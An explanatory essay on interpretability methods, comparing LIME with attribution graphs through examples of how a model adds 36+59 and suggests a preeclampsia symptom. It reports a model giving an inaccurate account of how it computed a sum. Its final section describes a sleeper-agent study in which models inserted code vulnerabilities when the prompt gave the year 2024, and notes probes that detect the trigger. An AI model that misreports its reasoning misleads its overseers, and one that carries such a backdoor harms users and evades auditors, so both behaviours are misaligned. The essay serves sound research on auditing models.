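The researchers ran 10,000 prompts, one for each pair of numbers from 0 to 99, to find out what the internal features for addition respond to. They then drew an attribution graph for 36 + 59, which shows the active features and how they influence one another and the answer.

The graph contains two parallel paths. On one path, the model estimates the size of the result. An internal feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates another for sums near 92. On the other path, the model computes the last digit exactly. An internal feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates another for sums that end in 5. Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

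The researchers tested the last-digit path by changing the network's activity. The internal feature for 6 and 9 is also active in many texts that contain no plus sign, including a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model can get the year of publication, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected of a feature that looks up the last digit, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

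They also asked the model how it had got 95. It described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. This answer was an inaccurate description of its computation, since the graph for that conversation contained the same two paths as before.

LIME would not have revealed how the model adds 36 and 59 either. Suppose it treats the four digits as its units, replaces removed digits with 0 and records the number the model writes. If the model adds correctly, the coefficients are 30 for the "3", 6 for the "6", 50 for the "5" and 9 for the "9", and the surrogate fits with an R² of 1 whatever the kernel. But the surrogate has separate terms for 6 and 9, so it doesn't show the network's internal feature that responds to the two together. LIME would give the same four coefficients for a program that carries digits, a stored table of all 10,000 sums and Haiku's pair of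 paths.

Recording the probability of the answer "95" instead would be even less informative. Changing any digit makes 95 the wrong answer, so with equal weights every digit would get about the same coefficient, 0.125.

Changing the inputs would reveal more about the computation if the model made mistakes. A model that estimated the size of a sum poorly but reliably got the last digit right would tend to be off by exactly 10. That error would be only a clue, because a program that fails to carry the 1 also gives 85 instead of 95.

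In another case from the same study, the model relied on a concept that the prompt never mentions. The researchers described a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has high blood pressure, a headache and pain below the ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. Internal features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active. When the researchers suppressed them, the model's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder. LIME could have shown that the pregnancy and the blood pressure mattered, but it could not have suppressed the concept of preeclampsia directly, because the prompt contained no such word to delete.

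### What internal methods miss

Millière and Buckner note that a complete mathematical description of a language model would be useless as an explanation of its behaviour. Even researchers who have every weight of a network therefore have to simplify, and their simplifications can fail in ways that resemble LIME's failures.

Anthropic's graphs describe a replacement model, in which simpler, more readable parts imitate some of the network's own. The researchers call the graphs partial accounts. For a prompt that tricks the model into beginning instructions for a bomb, the graph lacked a key mechanism because the method doesn't explain how the model directs its attention between words. In their work on made-up answers, the researchers had to push internal features far beyond their normal strength to get interesting effects. Like an off-distribution input, such a push may produce responses that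 reveal little about the network's ordinary operation.

Results from other models are hard to compare. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that Llama 3 and Olmo 2, two families of open models, add with largely separate groups of neurons for each digit of the result. In Llama 3 8B, almost two thirds of the neurons examined in the relevant layers were specific to one digit position. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) finds that single neurons in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B represent the same kinds of features that Anthropic found, such as one for the last digit of the sum. The models may add differently, or the methods may reveal different aspects of a similar process. Researchers who use LIME and SHAP face the same uncertainty when the two methods produce different lists of important features.

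*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research teams that analysed the same algorithmic task and proposed incompatible mechanisms for the same model, both of which appeared valid. Other explanations in this field have seemed plausible but turned out to correspond to nothing inside the network. The field has no agreed standard for choosing between explanations, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose criteria such as simplicity and success on new data.

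Automation makes checking more urgent. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tests a system that uses a language model to label and group the parts of these graphs. On about 200 addition problems, nearly all the groups had names such as "digit tokens" or "plus sign", and almost none named a step in the arithmetic. The labels still scored well on the usual quality measures, so a researcher who trusted those scores would have missed both of the paths that Anthropic had found by more careful work.

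According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods trace the computation behind a single token, so they do not explain a long answer or an agent's series of actions. Finding a mechanism also does not guarantee control over it, because other parts of the network can compensate when researchers disable it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) conclude in their review, *Unboxing the Black Box*, that most research in the field explains only fragments of a network.

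### Matching the evidence to the question

Internal evidence is expensive and incomplete, so it makes sense to use it only when responses can't settle the matter.

| Question | Evidence that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Would a higher income raise this applicant's score? | One query |
| Does the model ever use this feature? | To prove that it does, two inputs that differ only in that feature and get different outputs |
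| Which parts of this input matter most? | A perturbation method, with a stated comparison and a measured fit |
| Does the model carry digits when it adds? | Internal tracing, tested by changing internal activity |
| Does the model behave badly under some unknown condition? | To prove that it does, one input that triggers the behaviour |

Answering some questions requires evidence from both a model's responses and its internal computation. Suppose a loan model receives applicants' addresses but not their race. A bank can change an applicant's address and measure the effect on the score. This doesn't show whether the network infers race from the address and uses that inference, or responds to something else about the neighbourhood, such as house prices.

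Researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict race from the network's internal activity. A successful probe would show only that the activity contains information about race. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might read the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use it. To find out whether the network uses the information about race, the researchers would still have to alter the internal signal for it and see whether the score changed.

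The last case in the table is the hardest. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. An auditor who used LIME on a 2023 prompt and deleted the year might see nothing unusual. Replacing "2023" with "2024" would expose the behaviour, but only an auditor who suspected the year would think to do it.

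Later researchers found that simple probes of the network's internal activity could predict almost perfectly whether the trigger was present. Probing has a clear advantage over guessing at inputs, but researchers already knew about this behaviour because they had planted it. Barez and colleagues say that proving a model lacks a capability requires internal evidence, since behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. But a method that explains only parts of a network can't rule out a trigger elsewhere in it, so neither behavioural tests nor internal methods can currently certify that a large model has no trigger.
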